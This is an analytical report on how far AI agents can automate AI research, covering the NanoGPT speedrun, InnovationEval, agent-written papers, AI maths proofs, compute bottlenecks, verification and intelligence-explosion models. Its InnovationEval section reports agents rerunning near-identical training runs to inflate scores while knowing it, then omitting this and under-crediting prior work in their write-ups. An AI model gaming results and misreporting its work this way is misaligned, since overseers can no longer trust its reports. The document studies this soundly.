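The NanoGPT speedrun is a good test of this prediction. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, and since May 2024 contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. Some improvements were deep. Muon, a new optimizer (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters), cut training time by 21%, and adapting a pattern of connections from a 2015 computer-vision network to language models cut it by 8%. Others were shallow, such as lowering a cap on the model's outputs from 30 to 15.

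METR (2026) classified the records and found four that credited an AI agent alongside a person. All four were real improvements, but none was deep. One agent replaced slow loops with faster library calls, for a gain of about 1.2%, and another merged two GPU operations, for about 0.9%. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got similar results when he let an agent work on a related program for two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made training 11% faster. Karpathy said all the changes were real and he had missed them himself, but this wasn't groundbreaking research.

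In July, METR (2026) measured when the agents' returns ran out. Two of the contest's most active participants estimated that a 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR then ran six agents on a record from March and looked for each one's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people would have achieved as much (the $50,000 point in the example above). After more than $10,000 of spending, the horizons were between $0 and $3,000.

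GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero, because their apparent gains were random variation and disappeared when METR repeated the runs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real progress and then fell behind, as the model predicts. METR admits that its setup wasted money on experiments but doubts that a less wasteful one would have raised the agents' best scores. The estimates cover agents working alone, and a person using an agent might do better than either alone.

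Agents have achieved more with much larger compute budgets. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents spent two weeks on a version of the contest that allows changes to the optimizer and a few related settings. They used about 14,000 GPU-hours on 10,000 runs and reduced training steps by 2%, from the human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930.

### InnovationEval

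These contests start from a good solution and reward any improvement, however small. Epoch AI designed InnovationEval to test whether an agent can come up with a method as good as one from a recent paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results. The agents had to invent a new method of post-training, the stage in which developers improve a model that has already learned to predict text. Epoch compared the agents' gains over a strong baseline with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method human researchers published in January 2026.

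SDPO addresses a weakness in the usual way of training models on problems with checkable answers. As *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) explains, the model makes several attempts at a problem and gets a reward for each, often just right or wrong. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are the same and the model learns nothing. SDPO also uses feedback such as an error message. The model rereads its own answer with the feedback in view and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token. The training signal for a token is

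log(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

If a token's probability falls from 0.5 before the feedback to 0.05 after it, the signal is log(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. The model can therefore learn which part of its answer was wrong even when every attempt failed.

Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. Neither had seen the paper. They had to think of a method, implement it, interpret the results and keep going until they succeeded or gave up. Epoch later ran newer models that had probably seen the paper in training, and gave Fable 5 the paper's text in a separate test.

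| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain, after adjusting for training time |
| Fable 5 | None | No improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably memorised | Highest score, but below SDPO |
| Fable 5.1 | Probably memorised | Tried SDPO, gave up on it, and scored below it |
| Fable 5 | Had the full paper | Below SDPO |

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and at equal training time the legitimate part of the gain was only 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

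Both models' write-ups overstated the results. When the models got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. If such runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above a typical run, even if the method does nothing. The models' reasoning shows that both knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also described at length mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work the models had drawn on. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves.

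The comparison is hard on the agents in one respect, because Epoch picked SDPO already knowing that it worked. Most human teams that set out to invent a post-training method with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably not match it either. InnovationEval has used only one paper so far, so the 15% is a poor guide to how agents would do on other problems.

Fable 5 may also have been handicapped. According to *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender*, Anthropic screened prompts to the model for questions about AI model engineering, and either refused flagged prompts or sent them to the older Opus 4.8. Sol's result is therefore better evidence of what models could do in mid-2026.

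Newer models, including Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, may well do better. But their training data probably covers SDPO, so a fair test of their originality would need a more recent paper.

### When the agent already has the idea

None of the models that knew about SDPO matched it, so knowing the idea wasn't enough. This is evidence against a common view of AI research, that ideas are the hard part and everything after them is routine.

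GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It searched the starting code for the name "SDPO", but its write-up did not mention that its method came from earlier work. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO, got several negative results and moved on. It was hard to tell from its experiments whether an idea was bad or was good but had a bug or a poor setting. SDPO had already worked for its inventors, so an agent testing an idea of its own would have even less reason to persist.

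Earlier models also had difficulty reproducing methods without the original code. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether agents could reproduce 19 NanoGPT records, with hints that ranged from pseudocode to a paper-like description. The best agents recovered less than half of the speed-ups. By contrast, models almost always succeed on CORE-Bench, where they get the original code. A paper leaves out many small decisions that the code contains, and someone who has only the paper has to make them again.

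Models fall short of SDPO even when they know the method, so Sol's 15% probably reflects its execution as well as its ideas. But Epoch also read the submissions and found no useful innovation in them.

### Two open-ended projects

Unlike InnovationEval, which gave agents a score to improve, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave them research questions without one. The study took the questions from two unpublished, human-written papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and asked researchers who wrote those papers to review what the agents produced.

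One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken into traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's parameters. The other was how to build an alarm that warns users when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate because the incoming data has changed. Each agent ran Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own tokens, a separate allowance of GPU time and full internet access.

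The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software around the model, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. This surprised the project's collaborators, because nine of the eleven who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

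The reviewers rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |

Both papers scored higher for originality than for quality. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested their most ambitious ideas first, on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, and dropped them when the results were weak. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The alarm agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no signal inside the model could work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap", because a few failed attempts don't show that something is impossible.

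The agents also made poor use of good criticism. The AI reviewers available to them raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They never started over, although they finished with more than half of their token budget unused. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that compute is not the bottleneck for papers written by agents.

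Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, reports that some outside experts blamed the setup and thought a harness with tighter constraints would solve some of the problems. Kirgis and colleagues tested this by rerunning the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness. The new agent found a real dataset instead of relying on synthetic ones, but it used up its whole token budget in just over two days and made no original contribution.

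Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews, and both rejections look well founded.

Blind review has given a more favourable result. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes a system that submitted three papers. One of them, written entirely by AI, passed the first round of review at a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions, a much lower standard than that of the main NeurIPS conference.

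The case studies suggest that agents can come up with a first idea more easily than a second one after the first has failed. Researchers often reach an original method by asking why the obvious approach didn't work, but the agents rarely asked that question.

### New ideas in mathematics

In the spring of 2026, AI also seemed to be solving mainly the easier problems in mathematics. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao on a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. AI had helped solve about fifty of them, and about six hundred remained unsolved. Tao compared AI tools to machines that can jump over the lowest walls in a mountain range, and he expected the next big advance in models to clear a few more.

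Later results have gone much further. In November 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, November 2026). The usual way to multiply two matrices, here square grids of numbers with n rows, takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and decades of further work lowered the exponent to about 2.37. It can't go below 2, because any method has to read all n² numbers, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

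In October, OpenAI had published a method that reaches an exponent of 9/4, and outside researchers have since proved it again. The November paper proved that no method can do better, which is especially strong evidence of insight. An agent might find a faster method by trying many candidates, but no number of trials could show that every possible method needs at least n^2.25 steps. The model also can't have recalled the answer, since nobody knew it and many experts expected a different one.

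In the same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, solving another problem that had been open for decades. They said the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra (quoted in Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). They verified, simplified and clarified the proof.

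A computer can check that a proof is correct, but not that its ideas are new. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026) accepts OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, a part of quantum physics, but finds that OpenAI didn't properly credit the human work behind it. The write-ups in InnovationEval had the same fault. The originality of the matrix result is less in doubt, because any earlier proof of the exponent would have settled a famous question.

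### Whether machine learning has a comparable check

Proof-checking software checks whether each step of a proof is valid, usually within minutes and at little cost, so an agent can try thousands of strange ideas and discard the failures. A proof that passes remains valid and covers every case in the statement.

A machine-learning experiment gives weaker evidence than a proved theorem. It shows that a method did better on certain data, with a model of a certain size, by a margin that may be due to chance. Later work can narrow the conditions under which the method is useful, even if the original result wasn't wrong. For example, a later study of SDPO, *Denser ≠ Better*, found that the method can speed up learning in one domain but doesn't stop a model from forgetting earlier skills, and that training can collapse when the model moves to unfamiliar material.

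Some ideas take far more time and money to check than others. A NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes, though METR has to average many runs because the times are noisy. A company may have to spend millions of dollars on computing to confirm that a change to how it trains its largest models works. METR expects checks to be cheaper for post-training, running finished models efficiently and prompting them better. Cunningham and Shetty similarly expect agents to do well at improving prompts and harnesses, and to find the initial training of large models harder.

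Open-ended questions have no such check. A proof checker needs an exact statement, and "can researchers control a model's personality?" isn't one. Somebody first has to decide what would count as control. Decisions of this kind were a large part of what the agents in the case studies got wrong.

The ease of checking proofs probably explains much of the gap between mathematics and machine learning, but not all of it. InnovationEval had a numerical score, and the agents still failed. Each attempt used GPU time, so they could make far fewer attempts than a system that only has to write proofs. GPT-6.2 Astra is also newer than any model in InnovationEval or the case studies, and it might have done better on those tasks too.

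### How much progress depends on insight

Even if agents can't yet originate methods in machine learning, the NanoGPT records suggest that most of the field's progress doesn't come from new methods. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, a summary of METR's classification, attributes about 21x of the total 31x speed-up to shallow and moderate improvements. Because speed-ups multiply, deeper improvements account for only about 1.5x. Two of the largest single gains, of 32% and 30%, came from importing existing techniques from elsewhere, and both were larger than the gain from Muon.

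Progress has also been steady, with no long waits for a breakthrough. If every 1% had cost $2,500, the whole 31-fold speed-up would have taken about $860,000 of labour, spread over hundreds of small steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports from METR's interviews that most of the labour went into ideas that didn't work, so the work still needed judgment. But a team of agents with good taste and no insight could do a lot of it. *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research* reports never having seen a model produce a simple, neat idea, but suggests this might not matter much for automated research.

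This way of counting undervalues deep ideas, though. Lowering an output cap from 30 to 15 helps one small model, whereas Muon spread from the contest to some of the largest open models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Deep ideas also lead to shallow ones. A new optimizer comes with settings to tune, and the gains from tuning them would count as shallow, even though those gains wouldn't exist without the optimizer. In the apple-picking model, an insight grows a new branch, and some of its apples are low. Agents limited to recombination could therefore make fast progress for a while and then run short of ideas to recombine.

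Muon worked on both tiny and huge models, which is evidence against the more radical objection that insight may not help at all. Cunningham (2025) points out in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* that if the quality of ideas were random, thinking would be useless and progress would depend only on how many ideas researchers could test. An idea that worked on a tiny model would then have no better chance than any other on a huge one.

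Others credit scale, meaning ever more computing power, rather than ideas. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports experiments on algorithms from 2012 to 2023, in which new algorithms saved more computing power as models got bigger. Some of what looks like progress in ideas is therefore a result of growth in computing power. The ideas still matter, since a company that kept the algorithms of 2012 would miss savings that grow with scale. But the best ideas become harder to recognise, because a method that barely helps a small model may be the most valuable one for a large model. A person or agent that screens ideas with small experiments is likely to discard such a method.

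## Running and checking experiments

If a method helps only large models, finding out that it works takes a large training run, however good the code is. The hardest parts of AI research to speed up may therefore be running experiments, which takes computing power and time, and checking the results, rather than thinking. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its R&D compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training runs of its models.

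### Whether taste can replace experiments

Researchers develop taste by seeing many ideas succeed and fail. This taste is specific to their field, so a brilliant chemist starts out with poor instincts about training language models. It also goes out of date, because someone who learned which changes help a small model may be wrong about which help a model a thousand times larger. If this is right, an AI system that had read every paper and reasoned flawlessly would still need new experimental results to keep its judgment current, though its reasoning would help it choose more informative experiments.

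The opposing argument is that human research taste is probably far below its upper limit, because small differences between people seem to have large effects. The very best researchers may learn about ten times as much per experiment as those at the 90th percentile, although their brains and experience are much alike. A system with far better taste might infer the result of the next experiment from those people have already run. Supporters call the extreme case, in which each improvement in taste makes the next one come sooner, a "tastularity".

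The tenfold figure is a guess, and some of the gap between researchers comes from luck, colleagues and access to GPUs. More importantly, old results help only if they contain the answer. An excellent researcher might use records of training on German and Turkish to predict roughly what more Zulu text would do for a model. Those records would help much less in predicting the effect of an optimizer unlike any already tried. Taste can therefore save more experiments on familiar problems than on new methods. Even on familiar problems, current models' predictions in *TasteVal* are not accurate enough to replace the experiments.

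### How far labour can replace compute

Economists use production functions to describe how well one input can stand in for another. The usual one in this debate has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = (aC^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress, C is experimental compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and a is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ determines how easily labour can replace compute. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), and the two inputs are substitutes if this is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

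If C and L both start at 1 and a is 0.5, Y also starts at 1. When ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, adding labour shrinks L^ρ towards zero, and Y approaches a^(1/ρ). For ρ = −1 this limit is 1/0.5 = 2, so unlimited labour would double the pace. For ρ = −0.25 it is 0.5^(−4) = 16, a 16-fold increase.

| ρ | Elasticity | 10x labour | 100x labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
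| −0.25 | 0.8 | 2.7x | 5.3x | 16x |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2x | 10x | No limit |

At ρ = −1 the formula becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/L), which is Brooks's bound for a tool that makes half the work L times faster. His formula leaves out that researchers with more time can plan better experiments and so need fewer of them. Values of ρ closer to zero allow for this.

With ten times the labour, the first and last rows differ by less than a factor of two, so we will learn little about the cap from data from companies that have only begun to automate their research.

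The cap also depends on a. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts compute's share of research spending at about two-thirds. If companies pay for each input according to what it contributes, a equals that share, and the 2x cap falls to 1.5x and the 16x cap to about 5x.

### Why the estimates disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first empirical estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor in AI research. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, the two inputs must be easy to substitute for each other. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which would mean compute is no bottleneck.

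They then measured compute in units of frontier experiments, dividing each company's research compute by the compute it used for training that year. Because models have grown, the price of a frontier experiment has risen faster than wages, yet companies have still moved spending from staff to compute. This suggests that companies can't do without the experiments. The estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

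Cheaper compute eases the bottleneck if small experiments predict what happens in large models, but if only near-frontier runs are informative, each new generation of models makes research more expensive. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a reason to expect the second case, because much of the measured progress may come from a few innovations that help more at larger scales.

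Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes a good argument on the other side. Over the previous decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, but algorithmic progress didn't slow down. If the elasticity were zero and near-frontier experiments were the input that mattered, hiring more researchers couldn't have made up for the loss.

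The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that would make it nine times training compute, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of research. Using the wrong ratio could distort both results, but only if the true ratio changed over time. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they priced compute, their first estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make the inputs slight complements. They also assumed that AI did none of the research labour before 2025, so their data can't show how well AI labour replaces compute.

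Other figures in the debate come from outside AI research. An earlier Epoch AI post used an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 0.61, from a model of the whole economy. However, it uses "compute" to mean the computing power that runs the AI researchers, and it explicitly leaves out bottlenecks in experimental compute.

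| Basis of the estimate | Elasticity | Most that unlimited labour could speed up progress (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 2.58 | No limit |
| Whitfill and Wu, frontier experiments | About 0 | 1x (no gain) |
| American manufacturing | 0.7 | About 5x |
| Forethought's judgment | 0.83 to 1 | 32x to no limit |

Forethought has good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure. Manufacturing studies typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter ones. And AI researchers can test an idea on a smaller model, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Forethought also finds a cap below 10x implausible, but this is a weaker reason because whether the cap is that low is the point in dispute.

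Unlike extra labour, better experimental taste raises C in the formula, because Jaffe and Sherburn define taste as a multiplier on compute. The cap rises in proportion. If Opus 5.5's 2.3x multiplier held for a whole company, a cap of 2x would become 4.6x. It may not hold, because Jaffe and Sherburn measured it on single-GPU projects. But estimates based on headcount can easily miss such gains.

It would help to run the experiment Ho and Whitfill suggest, which gives researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measures how much each discovers. Cunningham and colleagues, who call the existing estimates inconclusive, want AI companies to publish how much compute they use for experiments in each area. In a research note on the same work, METR (2026) finds that the evidence for compute, data and other bottlenecks is not overwhelming. That seems right for compute. An elasticity of zero is hard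 to reconcile with the past decade, but a cap of 5x and no cap are both still plausible. Even an exact elasticity wouldn't show whether speed-ups compound, because the CES formula describes only one period at a time, as *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* points out.

### Experiments that have to wait for each other

More GPUs speed up research only when experiments can run at the same time. In the invented arithmetic study, each of the 18 runs uses 8 GPUs for 10 hours. A team with 16 GPUs needs 90 hours to finish them, while a team with 144 GPUs can run them all at once in 10. The extra 80 hours are accidental, because they come from a shortage of equipment. But if each study depends on the result of the one before, six such studies take at least 60 hours on the same kind of chip, however many GPUs the team has.

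Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that economic models of automated research overlook the limits on doing research in parallel. The models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. But no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements, usually in several rounds.

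Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", which covers whatever helps a group divide its work, coordinate it and combine the results. In this model, whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology, sets the pace of research. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been the scarcer input. Automation could reverse this by supplying millions of AI researchers before anyone knows how to keep them all usefully busy.

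AI agents should be easier to coordinate than human researchers because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. Saponati argues in *what if we make research compute-bound?* that much of science is slow because information spreads poorly between people. Papers leave out failed attempts, so each new lab has to rediscover what went wrong. Agents that kept a full record could remove much of this accidental difficulty. Trammell expects such advantages to produce a large but limited one-time gain.

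Running a few agents in parallel can help, but the gains are limited. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents raised the average best score on one programming problem by 21% over a single agent, but brought no gain on nanochat-autoresearch, a language-model training task. Letting the agents communicate didn't stop their progress from levelling off. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) reports that parallel agents without assigned work kept building the same feature. Its remedy is an adviser agent that gives each worker a different experiment.

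Sharing results can even make agents perform worse. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compares three ways of organising agents that speed up GPU programs: working independently, sharing what they learn, and sharing while each has a specialised role. Sharing with specialised roles produced the fastest programs in all seven comparisons, beating independent work by 1.9% to 27.5% and sharing alone by 1.3% to 33.9%. These ranges imply that sharing alone did worse than independent work at least once, probably because agents that see each other's early successes all start to pursue the same idea.

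Parallel work helps most when the experiments don't depend on each other. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent had its own robot and tested its own hypothesis, and adding agent-robot pairs sharply reduced the time needed to find a reliable way to train the robots.

For research on computers, *AIRA_2* (2026) proposes a formula for how performance P depends on the number of agents N and the time t:

P = 100 × g/(g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

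The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to data. Because of the logarithm, each extra agent adds less than the one before. But the formula implies that enough agents could get a perfect score in however short a time, which Trammell denies. The formula may be useful for planning with a few agents, but not for predicting what a million would do.

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun for a fixed time, to see at what size they start to duplicate each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that size changes.

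### What it takes to check a result

Verification means establishing that a claimed result is real, new and correctly described. Researchers often have to rerun an experiment to find out whether its result is real, which uses compute that could go to new experiments.

Suppose the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of two points. By a common rule of thumb, a gain of d points is convincing if it is at least twice its standard error, which requires about 8 × (2/d)² runs of each method. The three-point gain in the arithmetic study would need four runs of each method, one more than the team planned. A one-point gain would need 32 runs of each, or 5,120 GPU-hours in total at 80 GPU-hours per run, compared with 1,440 for the whole original study. Repeating runs is therefore essential for finding small improvements, unless someone can make training less noisy.

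Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 experiments nine times each to measure how much the results varied between repeated runs. A single result typically differed from its experiment's true average score by about a fifth of the typical change between one experiment and the next. Scoring a submission usually took under ten minutes, but other questions take far longer to answer, such as whether a change to a model's initial training still helps after post-training, or whether users still like the model a month later.

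People also have to check agents' write-ups for overstated results, as they did in InnovationEval. This checking is accidental complexity, but for now it takes up researchers' time.

Suppose a team has 80 hours a week for checking, and each claimed result takes four hours to check. If agents produce five claims a week, the team can keep up. If they produce 200, it can check only 20. If one claim in five is true, the team confirms four findings a week on average, and it would still confirm four if the agents produced 2,000 claims. Making experiments easier to run no longer helps, because the team is already using all its checking time.

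### AI reviewers

AI can also do some of the checking. Suppose an AI reviewer passes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Of the 200 weekly claims, 36 true ones and 32 false ones get through. The team still has time to check only 20 of these 68, but it now confirms about 11 findings a week instead of four. With a perfect reviewer it would confirm 20, the most it can confirm while people check every result themselves.

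The team could remove that ceiling by trusting the AI reviewer, but almost half of the findings it accepted would then be false. To bring that share below 5%, the reviewer would have to pass no more than about 1% of false claims. A reviewer can therefore save people a lot of time without being accurate enough to replace them. The accuracy it needs depends on what share of the agents' claims are true, so more careful agents would help as much as better reviewers.

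Evidence suggests AI reviewers are useful but miss a lot. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' projects anticipated many of the human experts' objections, but Anthropic's code reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed by hand every case of cheating that their AI auditor flagged. This catches false alarms, but it can't show how much cheating the auditor missed. AI saved them a lot of time in judging novelty. Spending even an hour searching the literature for each of the 540 submissions would have taken a person more than three months of full-time work.

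Adding reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Trammell notes that copies of a model have highly correlated biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. *AI-Supervisor* (2026) had agents look for gaps in existing research and keep only those they agreed on, which raised precision (the share of proposed gaps that were correct) from 0.24 for the best single agent to 0.30. Finding gaps is a different task from checking results, but we would expect a modest gain like this if the agents share blind spots.

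Researchers can also design experiments that need less review. For example, *TasteVal* has a hidden test set, so nobody has to rely on the Researcher's own account of how well it did. This works only when someone has already found a good metric. For an open-ended question, a reviewer has to judge whether the experiment answers it.

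## What the distinction implies for an intelligence explosion

Brooks's bound describes what happens when people get one better tool. The argument for an intelligence explosion adds a feedback loop, in which better agents do more research and that research produces even better agents. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues point out that this may not follow, because even fully automated research will slow down if the difficulty of finding improvements rises fast enough.

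### The premises

An explosion driven by software alone, with a fixed stock of chips, requires four things to be true:

1. Agents take over implementation.
2. The remaining human work is small, or agents can take it over too.
3. A shortage of computing power doesn't cap the pace of research.
4. Each improvement in software yields enough extra research to make the next one come sooner.

Leading AI companies have already automated much of their implementation work. Brooks's bound implies that this automation gives only a one-time gain, because once writing code takes no time, better coding agents provide no further gain.

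The premise about human work covers both accidental and essential work, because a sign-off that company procedure requires can delay the loop as much as a hard conceptual problem can. The premise about compute is unsettled, since the evidence is consistent with both a cap of about 5x and no cap.

If all four premises hold, the AI research workforce could be very large. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once agents reach expert level at today's running costs. At the current pace of efficiency gains, this workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. But progress would not speed up if the difficulty of finding improvements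 grew faster than the workforce.

### When each doubling comes sooner

Let S be the level of software, measured by how much AI research a fixed stock of chips can do, and let R be all the research done so far. Suppose software grows as a power of cumulative research:

S = R^r

To double S, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling multiplies R by the same factor again, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But software is now twice as good, so the same chips do research twice as fast. Therefore

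time for a doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

With r = 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last and takes 0.89 times as long. With r = 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the sixth takes under 7 months with r = 1.2 and 53 months with r = 0.7. With r = 1, every doubling takes equally long.

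If r stayed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would occur within about nine years. This can't happen, so r must eventually fall. Some improvements can be made only once. Tadepalli gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data.

### Estimates of r

If S = R^r, the growth rate of software is r times the growth rate of cumulative research, so researchers can estimate r by dividing the first rate by the second. Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Dividing the natural logarithms of these figures gives an r of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

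Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth made the best-known estimate of r in Forethought's 2025 report on software intelligence explosions. They compared how quickly efficiency had doubled in several areas of software with how quickly research inputs had grown, and put r between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later gave a central estimate of 1.2, with a range that extends well below 1. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) found a lower value for computer chess, while Ho and Whitfill found higher ones for language models and computer vision. Tadepalli collects these estimates, and the last column below shows the formula's result for each.

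| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Eth | None given | 1–4 | 1.00–0.59 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |

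Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend below it. There is also reason to think such estimates are too high. Tadepalli divides by growth in staff, but companies were also buying much more computing power for experiments, which must explain some of the progress. Progress that came from extra chips shouldn't count towards r, because the chips are fixed in a software-only explosion. If staff and experimental compute both grew about threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, dividing Tadepalli's 0.92 by the natural logarithm of 3 gives 0.84, below the break-even point of 1.

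Chan and colleagues use central values of 1.2 to 1.9 for r and calculate that progress could become ten times faster than today within about 1.5 years of full automation. The timing is sensitive to r and to how fast software is improving when automation is complete. If software is improving threefold a year, the formula gives about five years for r = 1.2 and under two years for r = 1.9. If it is improving tenfold a year, the times drop to about 2.3 years and 10 months.

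### Human work that doesn't shrink

The derivation assumed full automation. Suppose instead that people have to do a tenth of the work in every project, while software speeds up the rest by a factor of S. By Brooks's formula, research speed is then 1/(0.1 + 0.9/S), which can never exceed 10. Each doubling still needs 1.78 times as much research as the last if r is 1.2.

The table gives the months each doubling takes if the first takes a year. For simplicity, it holds research speed constant within each doubling.

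| Doubling | No human work | Human share stays at 10% | Human share starts at 10% and halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 10.7 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| 3rd | 9.5 | 12.4 | 10.2 |
| 4th | 8.5 | 14.4 | 9.2 |
| 5th | 7.6 | 18.9 | 8.3 |
| 6th | 6.7 | 27.6 | 7.4 |

If the human share stays fixed, the acceleration ends after the second doubling of software, but if the share halves with each doubling, the acceleration continues almost as if there were no human work. For the acceleration to continue at r = 1.2, the human share has to fall by more than 44% with each doubling.

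This applies only to human work that grows with the amount of research. If a person must approve every experiment, the human share stays fixed. But if people meet once a week to set priorities, their hours don't grow as the agents do more, although each meeting has to cover more work.

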